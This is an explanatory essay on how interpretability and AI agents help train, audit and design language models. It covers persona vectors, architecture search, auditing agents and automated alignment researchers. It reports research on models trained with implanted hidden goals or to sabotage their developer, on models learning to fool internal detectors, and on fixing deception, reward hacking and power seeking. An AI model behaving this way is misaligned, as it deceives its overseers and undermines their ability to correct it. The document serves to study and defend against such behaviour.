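Persona vectors are steering directions for character traits. Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced them in July 2025 and studied malice, flattery and a tendency to invent facts in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each trait, a language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage it. The persona vector is the difference between the studied model's average activations when it answers under the two kinds of instructions. When the researchers fine-tuned models on flawed data, the shift in activations along this vector predicted how strongly the trait would appear afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

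They used the vectors in two ways. To screen data before training, they computed a score for each example:

score = (*a*(data) − *a*(model)) · *v* ÷ ‖*v*‖

Here *a*(data) is the average activation over the response in the training data, and *a*(model) is the average over the response the model would have given by itself. A high score means the example would push the model towards the trait. The score flagged some harmful examples that a language model reading the same text had missed.

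To keep a model from acquiring a trait during fine-tuning, researchers added the trait's vector to the model's activations, then removed the vector afterwards. This works because the added vector already supplies the trait, so training shifts the weights less toward producing it. The method preserved the model's general knowledge better than steering the finished model away from the trait.

The American company Goodfire used a model's internal features as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For open questions, a reliable rating usually requires a person or another large model. In early 2026, Goodfire instead trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B to detect claims that the model had probably invented, and rewarded the model for correcting or withdrawing them. Goodfire reported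 that the resulting system made 58% fewer false claims, with no loss on standard tests. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that training on an internal signal can make that signal less reliable, because the model may learn to satisfy the detector.

A training algorithm can also use attention patterns to identify which parts of an answer matter. Reinforcement learning on mathematics typically gives every token in a correct solution the same credit, whether it begins a new step or is a comma. In October 2025 Yang Li and colleagues used attention to find tokens that begin a planned stretch of reasoning and tokens that many later tokens attend to. They gave these tokens extra credit and reported better results on puzzles and mathematics with small Qwen models. Interpretability directly improved the training of a skill in this case, though there is no public evidence that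 a leading developer uses the method.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic described a case in which reading activations helped to find faulty training data. The tool was a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation vector *h* into a short text *z*, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Training minimises the average reconstruction error:

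‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²

This rewards texts that preserve the information in the activation. The two copies first train on summaries of the text that led to each activation. They account for 30 to 40% of the variation in the vectors after this stage, and 60 to 80% after reinforcement learning.

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the decoded texts mentioned the language of the answer long before the model began to write in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. They suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker. The prompt in the Russian case mentioned vodka, but the model still switched to Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

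Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. They found the fault while Anthropic was testing the model before release. Engineers could probably also have found it by searching for examples whose prompt and response were in different languages, but the researchers knew what to look for from the decoded texts.

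Researchers can also use the method to test its readings. As Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyme, the decoded text showed one line ahead that the model planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to describe a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house".

However, the decoded texts often contain false details, so Anthropic relies on themes that recur over several tokens and checks them by other means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also says the tool takes too much computation to run on every token of a long conversation, since it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. In another test, an automated auditor had to discover why a deliberately corrupted model behaved oddly, without seeing the data that had caused the behavior. It succeeded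 in 12 to 15% of attempts with the tool and in under 3% without it.

### New abilities or different behaviour?

Most of these methods change what a model tends to do, and few give it new skills. Persona vectors affect its character. Fact editing adds knowledge, but only in small pieces. Goodfire's rewards make a model more truthful, which would be useful in a research agent, but don't teach it to solve harder problems.

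The distinction is harder to draw for reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) reviews evidence that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that a model already has. Given enough attempts, a model often solves as many problems before this training as after it. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 96% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Other studies in the review found solutions that the model produced only after the training. The two sets of studies could both be right if reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities by teaching it to combine basic skills it has already learned.

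If a model already has an ability, steering might bring it out with less compute than training. In 2025, Constantin Venhoff and colleagues tried this by adding steering vectors for reasoning steps to models without reasoning training. On mathematics problems, they closed up to 91% of the performance gap to a reasoning model while steering only about 12% of the tokens. But they needed the reasoning model to determine when to apply each vector, so that model had to be trained first.

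Bringing out a hidden ability can still make a model more capable in practice. If a model's success rate rises from 5% to 50%, it needs on average a tenth as many attempts to solve each problem, which makes a research agent far more useful. The objection that a method "only changes behaviour" is therefore weaker for reasoning than for character traits.

### Could an AI improve itself by direct edits?

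Today an AI system with access to its own weights could edit them, but it would gain little. It could add thousands of facts, but it would risk damaging other knowledge, and it could get the same facts by searching for them. AI agents could make many such edits, but editing isn't limited by a shortage of labour.

Skills are harder to edit than facts. ROME uses a formula to calculate the weight change that edits a fact, but there is no known equivalent for making a model better at designing experiments. Hu and colleagues describe research in which the gains from reinforcement learning were spread across the entire network, and a case in which adding a very small set of weights was enough to produce reasoning. The second result shows that an improvement doesn't have to involve a large change to the model, but the researchers found those weights through ordinary training and only afterwards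 explained some of what the weights did. Orgad and colleagues, who are optimistic about targeted repairs, say these are "not yet fully practical".

Zhang and colleagues argue that making models larger is running into bottlenecks, so further progress will have to come from improving their internals. The gains of 2026 don't support this so far. Coding agents improved greatly within months, and no developer has attributed that improvement to direct edits to a model.

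A more realistic route is for an AI system to improve its successor's training by finding harmful examples or designing better rewards. Orgad and colleagues cite a robotics project that estimated how each training demonstration affected the robot's performance and dropped the harmful ones. The project achieved the best results to date with 33% of the original data. This method traces behaviour to data rather than to internal components, so it counts as interpretability only in the broad sense. Unlike a direct edit, it takes effect only after another training run.

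## Architecture search by AI agents

An AI system that gains little from editing its own weights can still help design its successor's architecture, which is the choice of layers, what each layer computes and how they connect. Agents can search for a better architecture by trial and error without knowing why the one they find works. If they do this well enough, interpretability has less to contribute to the search.

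Automated search is older than language models. In conventional neural architecture search, a program tries combinations from a menu that people have written. A language model can also write code for a layer that nobody put on the menu. Most of the agent systems repeat four steps:

1. A language model reads earlier results and proposes a new design as code.
2. The system trains a small model with that design.
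3. It scores the model, typically on its loss and on a few standard tests.
4. It keeps or discards the design, records the result and starts again.

Training uses most of the computing power, so the models are small. But a design that helps a model with 20 million parameters may not help one with 20 billion. MiniMax's hybrid models, for example, fell behind at multi-step reasoning only as they got larger. Testing every design at full size would avoid this problem, but a laboratory would have enough computing power for only a handful of tests.

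### Search with an exact score

The problem hardly arises when the score measures exactly what the developer wants. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of the same name that improves computer programs. Gemini models rewrite earlier programs from a database, automatic evaluators run and score the new versions, and the best ones go into later prompts. A program that does the same calculation in less time is better, and software can check both the result and the speed.

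AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. This made one of Gemini's kernels (small, heavily used programs that run on the chip) 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have accounted for about 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a standard attention algorithm, by up to 32.5%. Its rule for scheduling jobs in data centres recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

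Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that their system accelerated the training of the language model it runs on, a real but small case of AI improving AI. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that engineers regularly used the system to design the company's next AI chips. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. The speed-ups in Google's kernels did not require anyone to explain a trained model's internals.

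In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees (Kahn, 2026), released a much simpler system called autoresearch. The blogger kenhuangus describes it as about 630 lines of code for training a small language model on one graphics chip. A person writes instructions in a text file. An agent then edits the training program, trains the model for five minutes and checks the validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of unseen text.

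The agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*. Together they cut the time to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. But the blogger adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, reports that some gains from one session did not recur in the next, and worries about running hundreds of experiments against the same validation data. If one in 40 useless changes looked good by chance, 700 of them would produce about 17 false improvements. According to the technology site Noqta, the 11% gain came from applying the 20 changes to a larger model, so at least some of them were real improvements.

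### ASI-Arch

A new kind of layer is harder to score than a faster program. ASI-Arch, a system built mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, attracted attention in July 2025 with a paper that called its results an "AlphaGo moment", after the program that beat the best human Go players. The revised version, retitled *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives more detailed results.

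The search started from DeltaNet, a model built on the delta rule. One agent proposed and coded new designs, a second trained them, and a third analysed the results. They could also consult about 150 summaries of ideas from 100 papers on linear attention. Each design received this score:

score = ⅓ × (σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on tests) + rating by a language model)

The sigmoid σ flattens large improvements so that no single measure dominates. This also gives the rating, which covers qualities such as novelty and elegance, more influence late in the search.

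ASI-Arch trained 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters each, using about 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour). 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five finalists with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

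| Model | Tests used in the search | New tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best finalist | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Weakest finalist | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |
| Average of the five | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that the best finalist gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, almost three times as much as Mamba2, the strongest human design they tested. However, the five finalists gained 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search but only 0.29 on new ones, which suggests that the search partly selected designs that got lucky on the first set. The weakest finalist matched DeltaNet and scored below Mamba2.

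The finalists also trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42 to 99% more memory. All the models trained on the same amount of text, but DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48% more in the time the finalists took. The gain might have disappeared in a comparison at equal training time.

The search also drew on earlier work. A language model traced 52% of the design ideas to the papers, 38% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10% to neither. Under 7% of the ideas in the 105 best designs were original, and most of those designs combined familiar gates and convolutions. However, the agents ran on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extended the approach to training data and training algorithms, and again started the architecture search with ideas from about 100 papers.

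### Later searches in 2026

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) presented two agent systems, AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*, two of the agents' designs beat Meta's Llama 3.2 architecture by 2.4% and 3.8% on standard tasks, with a billion parameters and a fixed amount of training text. On two long-text tests, the agents' designs came within 3% of the best human ones but did not match them. An earlier automated search at Meta that didn't rely on agents, described in *Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), had already gained about 2% over Llama 3.2, so agents probably account for only part of the improvement.

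*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most careful search so far. It used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, which were assigned different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. The agents kept private notes and shared their results. They started from Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a recent delta-rule layer, and could make 80 proposals. Two other agents reviewed each proposal before any training.

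Liu and colleagues avoided ASI-Arch's main weakness by giving every design the same amount of training compute and rejecting any that took at least 1.2 times as long per training step as GDN2. The winner, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a vector *c* to the layer's matrix memory *S*. In simplified form:

*y* = *S q* + *c*

The vector *c* contributes the same information to every query *q*, while the contribution of the matrix *S* depends on the query. When the memory makes an error, CFDN corrects *c* first and then uses *S* to fit the remaining error. An earlier version used the opposite order, which improved perplexity but hurt retrieval and common-sense reasoning. One of the agents noticed the trade-off and reversed the order.

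| | GDN2, 150 million parameters | CFDN, 150 million | GDN2, 1.3 billion | CFDN, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 43.60% | 43.29% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Finding a fact in a long text | 25.79% | 29.76% | 66.86% | 67.29% |

CFDN was better on all three measures at the larger size, even though the search had trained only 63 candidates. But results from the small models poorly predicted where it would be better. Its lead in finding facts shrank from 4 points to 0.4, while a slight deficit in common-sense reasoning became its largest advantage. GDN2 also fell from first to last among three human-designed layers on common-sense reasoning. The larger size, 1.3 billion parameters, is still tiny compared with leading models, none of which is publicly known to use an architecture from any of these searches.

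### Small tests based on known mechanisms

Understanding could help most by making the small tests more predictive. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), Poli, Thomas and colleagues proposed a way to do this called mechanistic architecture design (MAD). They assume that a good language model has to be good at several simple operations on tokens, so they test each operation separately in a model with two blocks, each roughly equivalent to one transformer layer.

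| Task | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Return the value that followed a key earlier in the text | "a 2 c 4 a" → "2" |
| Fuzzy recall | The same, with keys and values several tokens long | "(a c) (2 5) (a c)" → "2 5" |
| Noisy recall | The same, with irrelevant tokens in between | "a # 2 # c 4 a" → "2" |
| Selective copying | Repeat the meaningful tokens in order | "a # c # # t" → "a c t" |
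| Compression | Pack a text into one vector from which a small network can recover each token | "a e c b" → one vector → "a", "e", "c", "b" |
| Memorisation | Learn fixed pairs during training | "a" always goes with "b" |

The recall tasks continue a series of tests that began with induction heads. The compression task comes from a later finding by Neel Nanda and colleagues that early layers gather information from several tokens at one position, and later layers decode it there. Interpretability thus helped to choose the tasks, but scoring a design requires checking only its answers.

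Poli and colleagues scored 21 small designs and trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, to test whether the scores predicted perplexity on real text. They improved Hyena in steps, for instance by adding attention layers. The average score rose linearly as perplexity fell, at every compute budget they tried. Their best hybrids had up to 20% lower perplexity than strong transformer, Hyena and Mamba models trained with the same compute.

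The correlation is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because it rests on a few variants of Hyena. The check on Mamba used only two designs, which is too few to test a correlation. The relationship was noisier across different families of architecture, where designers most need predictions. Scores on memorisation hardly differed between designs and had no predictive value. Transformers fell behind all the alternatives when the language models read individual bytes instead of the usual tokens, so no fixed set of scores can be used to rank designs correctly for every kind of data. Two-block models also can't test designs that mix more than two kinds of layers for moving information between tokens.

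The method can also take a lot of compute. A single run takes minutes, but covering all the difficulty levels and training settings that Poli and colleagues list would take almost 400 runs per design. At two minutes each, that would be 13 GPU-hours, more than twice what ASI-Arch used to train and test a small language model, so a large search would need a shorter version of the method.

### How much a cheap test can save

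Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 GPU-hours, and one design in 100 is good. If a full test takes 5 GPU-hours and always detects a good design, the laboratory can test 2,000 designs and find 20 good ones.

Now suppose a shortened set of token tasks costs half a GPU-hour, and only the best-scoring tenth of designs get the full test. The average cost per design falls to 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1 GPU-hour, so the laboratory can screen 10,000 designs, of which 100 are good. How many it finds depends on how often a good design passes the cheap test. In general, the number of good designs it finds changes by this factor:

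*p* ÷ (*k* + *c*/*C*)

Here *p* is the chance that a good design passes, *k* is the share of all designs that pass, and *c* and *C* are the GPU-hours needed for the low-compute test and the full test. The table also shows the results if the full test takes 500 GPU-hours because it uses a larger model.

| | Full test costs 5 GPU-hours | Full test costs 500 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Designs examined without the cheap test | 2,000 | 20 |
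| Designs examined with it | 10,000 | 198 |
| Good designs found without it | 20 | 0.2 |
| Found if the cheap test is no better than chance (*p* = 0.1) | 10 | 0.2 |
| Found if 60% of good designs pass (*p* = 0.6) | 60 | 1.2 |

A predictive low-compute test triples the yield when full tests need little compute and multiplies it by six when they need a lot. A useless one halves the yield in the first case and barely reduces it in the second. However, the formula applies to any low-compute test, whatever its source. Training a very small language model for five minutes is also such a test, and it doesn't require understanding any circuits.

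### Can scores replace explanations?

People who expect search to make explanation unnecessary can cite several successes. AlphaEvolve's programs run in production, and by 2021 an automated search had found that short convolutions help transformers. Qiu and colleagues found the best place for an attention gate by comparing 30 variants. Agents also reduce the effort each attempt takes. When small tests mislead, a laboratory can train a design at several sizes and extrapolate, as Acun and colleagues do, which also requires no theory of the mechanism.

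The opposing argument is that a company can afford to train its largest model only once or twice, so it needs a reason to believe that a design will still work at that size. More search doesn't provide that reason, and it can make the results more misleading, because the top score among thousands of noisy results is more likely to be a fluke. An explanation of what a layer does, such as how many key-value pairs its memory can hold, lets researchers predict where the layer will fail and helps them decide what to score.

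Liu and colleagues show that the choice of what to reward matters. They ran a second search that rewarded only text prediction. The winning architecture had a lower perplexity than CFDN on one of the two text collections (46.4 against 52.3), but it did worse on the other and was worse at retrieval and common-sense reasoning. They argue that averaging over many tokens hides the few that show whether a model retrieves the right fact. Autoresearch relies on such an average. Arora and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2023 through ordinary error analysis.

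The second position is stronger for architectures, and the first for kernels, where the score is exact. But the understanding that has demonstrably helped agents is mostly ordinary knowledge of the field. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the best design scored 1.04 on their combined measure when the agents had scientific backgrounds and 0.54 when they didn't. The experiment ran each condition only once, and the backgrounds covered fields like Bayesian filtering, not findings about trained models. Nobody has published a direct comparison of the same agents searching on the same budget with and without access to interpretability results.

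Such a comparison would be hard to control, because agents can now find those results themselves. People originally selected the library of ideas for ASI-Arch, but Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compile one instead. The best design scored 2.55 with the AI's library and 2.52 with the human one, a smaller difference than between two runs with the same setup. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) likewise has a language model choose both the starting design and the range of alternatives, and a conventional algorithm then searches that range. A published explanation of a model's internals can therefore influence an architecture search even if no human designer has read it.

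## AI agents that study and modify models

An agent that can read published interpretability results might also produce new ones. If agents did this well, explaining models would no longer depend on a few human specialists, and the agents could apply what they learned to the next model. Researchers have been automating interpretability work since 2023, starting with the most repetitive part.

### Labelling neurons

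Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages of text together with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description, such as "references to films and entertainment".
2. GPT-4 sees the description without the activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron responds to each token of a text.
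3. Software compares the predictions with the real activations. A description scores 1 if they match perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

About 1,000 descriptions, a third of one per cent of the total, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI raised the scores by having GPT-4 generate counterexamples and revise its descriptions, but people still wrote better ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, the method also worked less well on larger models.

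*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested these descriptions more strictly. A neuron labelled "years", for instance, should activate on every mention of a year and on nothing else, and changing its activation should change how the model handles years. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts in their labels. An agent that edited neurons based on such labels would mostly be guessing.

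### Finding and explaining circuits

Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits in 2023. Their program, ACDC, takes a model, prompts on which the model shows some behaviour, and altered prompts on which it doesn't. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose edges carry information between components. It works backwards from the output and cuts one edge at a time by replacing what the edge carries with the value from an altered prompt. If the model's predictions hardly change, the edge stays cut. The edges that remain at the end form the circuit.

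For a task that involves comparing years, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and people had already found all 68 by hand. But ACDC removes edges that have little effect on the model's output, and the result depends heavily on the cutoff for "little". In the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", ACDC missed attention heads that make the right answer less likely.

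A program like this locates a circuit without explaining what its parts do. In 2024 Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues built MAIA, an agent that designs experiments to find out what neurons in image-recognition models do. It looks at the images that activate a neuron most, generates or edits images to test an idea, measures the response and revises its description. It did about as well as human experts on artificial neurons whose function the researchers knew. It still needed supervision, partly because it tended to seek confirmation of its first idea.

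In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a similar agent for language models. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits, one at a time, with tools for viewing attention patterns and swapping activations between prompts. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component, and many of its explanations matched the published ones.

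Haklay and colleagues found two reasons to doubt this apparent success. Claude did about as well when they gave it a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one go, so designing its own experiments had added little. It had also memorised the "Mary and John" circuit, including the numbers of its attention heads. When they mixed noise into the experimental results, accuracy fell sharply only once more than 70% was noise. Claude was evidently using the evidence, but it may have needed very little of it.

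The published answers weren't fully reliable either. Researchers had labelled one attention head in a small model a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts it gave its highest attention weight to the previous token only 42% of the time.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of memorisation by using 84 small transformers that carry out simple programs, such as counting or sorting, so the role of each of their 163 components is known. The paper's agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by intervening on the component, with up to three attempts.

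| Model running the agent | Components assigned the right role | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The first column makes the agents look better than they are, because there are only five roles and one accounts for 72 of the 163 components. Always choosing that role would score 44%. The descriptions are a better guide to the agents' ability, and they are much weaker.

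Most failures came at the testing stage. The three stronger models nearly always proposed a claim their observations supported, but then planned a test that missed part of it or wrote code that crashed. Skipping the tests lowered these models' role accuracy by only 4 to 7 percentage points. Without a prescribed workflow, they often skip them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran a causal experiment on only 15 of 31 tasks, and on four it guessed from the examples without loading the model.

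Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model. Human judges rated 8 of Claude's 10 component descriptions correct, 6 of GPT-5.4's and 1 of Gemini's. Gemini repeatedly described signals that merely correlate with the answer as producing it.

### Choosing features

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested ten newer agents on finding a feature for a given concept, such as cats, job postings or Portuguese text. The agent has to choose from the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 9B. It writes test sentences, sees which features respond, narrows the list and submits one. A feature then gets three scores, relative to or alongside one that human experts had selected:

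- *Prominence* is how highly the feature ranks among all the features active on the right texts. The experts' feature scores 100 by definition.
- *Selectivity* is how well it separates those texts from similar ones, for example Portuguese from English text about Portugal.
- *Steering* is how much more of the concept appears in the model's answers when the feature is added to its activations.

| | Prominence | Selectivity | Steering | Average |
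|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The average somewhat understates how well the agents did. GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' choice, but it scored 4 on prominence because it activates weakly. The steering gap matters more for anyone who wants to change a model, and even the best agent scored little more than half as high as the experts on steering.

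The models make odd mistakes. Claude Opus 5 rejected a promising "cat" feature after discovering that it also responded to "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", as a careful researcher would. But for Portuguese, it submitted a feature even though it had measured a stronger response to English (4.50) than to Portuguese (3.81). Scores rose with the models' general ability, so newer models will probably do better.

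### Auditing agents and activation oracles

An audit looks for problems in a model without knowing in advance what they are. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an investigator agent that can chat with a model, search its training data and look at its features. Anthropic tested the agent on a model with an implanted hidden goal. In one transcript, the agent suspected from the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked for advice on a trip to Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water.

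The investigator agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on early ideas. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. A second agent, which writes tests for a specified behaviour, distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. A third found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours through conversation alone, but a person had to read its many transcripts.

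Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to finding the hidden goal. This is some of the best evidence that information about a model's internals helps an agent, although Anthropic had developed the investigator on the same game it used for the test. Anthropic later released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted behaviours, to compare tools more systematically. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones, though the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

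Activation oracles, which Anthropic presented in December 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. A researcher inserts an activation vector into the oracle's input and asks, say, what the model is planning. Researchers train the oracle on vectors for which they already know the answer. The output is an ordinary sentence, so an agent can use it without special analysis. But an oracle, like a natural language autoencoder, can give a plausible answer that the activation doesn't support. Anthropic has also trained models to report behaviours they picked up during fine-tuning. A developer can learn from such a report what is wrong, but not which weights to change.

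### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026 agents showed that they could fix faults in models without much of this understanding. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, working with Anthropic, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small open models:

- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty
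- giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and to instructions hidden in data
- power seeking, reward hacking, social bias and privacy violations

After other agents had surveyed the literature, five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 graphics chip, and received a score from a separate evaluator. The agents could see one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

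On each test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five tests, so a method that fails to improve one of them scores zero. This mattered because when agents worked on a single test for hidden instructions, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test, but 2% on one related test and −12% on another.

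Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, with the full set of tests, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The method that Claude agents had found earlier for supervising a strong model with a weak one carried over less well.

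The fixes may have made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but their instruction-following check used only 200 prompts and could miss a drop of about 10 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't see a result and try again, while the agents' best method is the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, the agents averaged 85% and the human ideas 20%, but Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one. Surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose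 their own.

These agents improved training. Chen and colleagues' breakdown of all 1,601 proposed methods lists no circuit analysis. Simpler interpretability tools do appear in it, though, and 24% of the methods used steering. Chen and colleagues reran the work on sycophancy with some of the options removed:

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on data of their own design | 4.5% |
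| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data only | 6.0% |
| The same as the first row, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Anything, including steering | 26.4% |

Most of the gain comes from self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the token probabilities of a better-behaved version of itself, the teacher. The best unrestricted method steered the teacher away from sycophancy before distillation, so that the model had better answers to learn from. Each row is a single run on one fault, so the size of steering's contribution is uncertain.

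The agents also drew on published interpretability research. The winning method for deception trained only the attention layers. In its write-up, the agent cited Mor Geva's work on how feed-forward layers store facts and explained that leaving those layers unchanged should preserve the model's knowledge, but nobody tested whether this helped.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which went through Anthropic's full procedure. So a weaker model can do useful work on its stronger successor without explaining the successor's mechanisms. Little in this process is specific to safety, and a laboratory could use a coding test as the target instead.

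### Could an AI tune its own circuits?

Some people in AI safety worry about a more direct route, in which an AI with good enough explanations of its own network could inspect millions of small circuits and adjust each one to work better. The work takes patience and repetition, and AI systems are better at that than at conceptual breakthroughs. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) consider interpretability that AIs can use much riskier than interpretability for people, and they point to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons as a step in that direction. This route is also closer to recursive self-improvement as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described it in 2008, with an AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on.

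If studying a circuit takes an agent ten minutes, 1,000 agents can get through a million circuits in a week, so the amount of work is no obstacle. An agent can also study a network as large as its own by taking one piece at a time and keeping notes, which answers the objection people sometimes raise that a network would have to be larger than itself to understand itself.

Wrong explanations are a bigger problem. The best agent in Khan and colleagues' tests got a component's role right 79% of the time. If errors were independent, an agent with that accuracy would get all the roles in a ten-component circuit right 9% of the time (0.79¹⁰), and those of all 26 heads in the "Mary and John" circuit 0.2% of the time.

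The agent could still try an edit and keep it only if the model improves. But then the test does most of the work, and small improvements are expensive to detect. Say an edit changes the answer to one question in 1,000, for a net gain of one right answer in 10,000. Distinguishing that from chance takes about 400,000 questions:

*n* = 4 × 0.001 ÷ 0.0001² = 400,000

At 400,000 answers per circuit, testing a million circuits would take 400 billion answers. Measuring the loss instead would take fewer, but a model with a lower loss on text isn't necessarily a better researcher.

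The effects of local edits also don't simply add up. When heads back each other up, as the name movers and their substitutes do, an agent that tests one change at a time can miss that they matter. Testing pairs would take far more tests, since a million circuits form about 500 billion pairs. The long series of fact edits that eventually ruined the models also suggest that edits can interact. Chen and colleagues found that fixes for different faults can coexist. When agents worked on ten faults at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, 116 of 340 submissions improved all ten. But those were training runs, in which all the adjustable weights could adapt to one another, rather than separate local edits.

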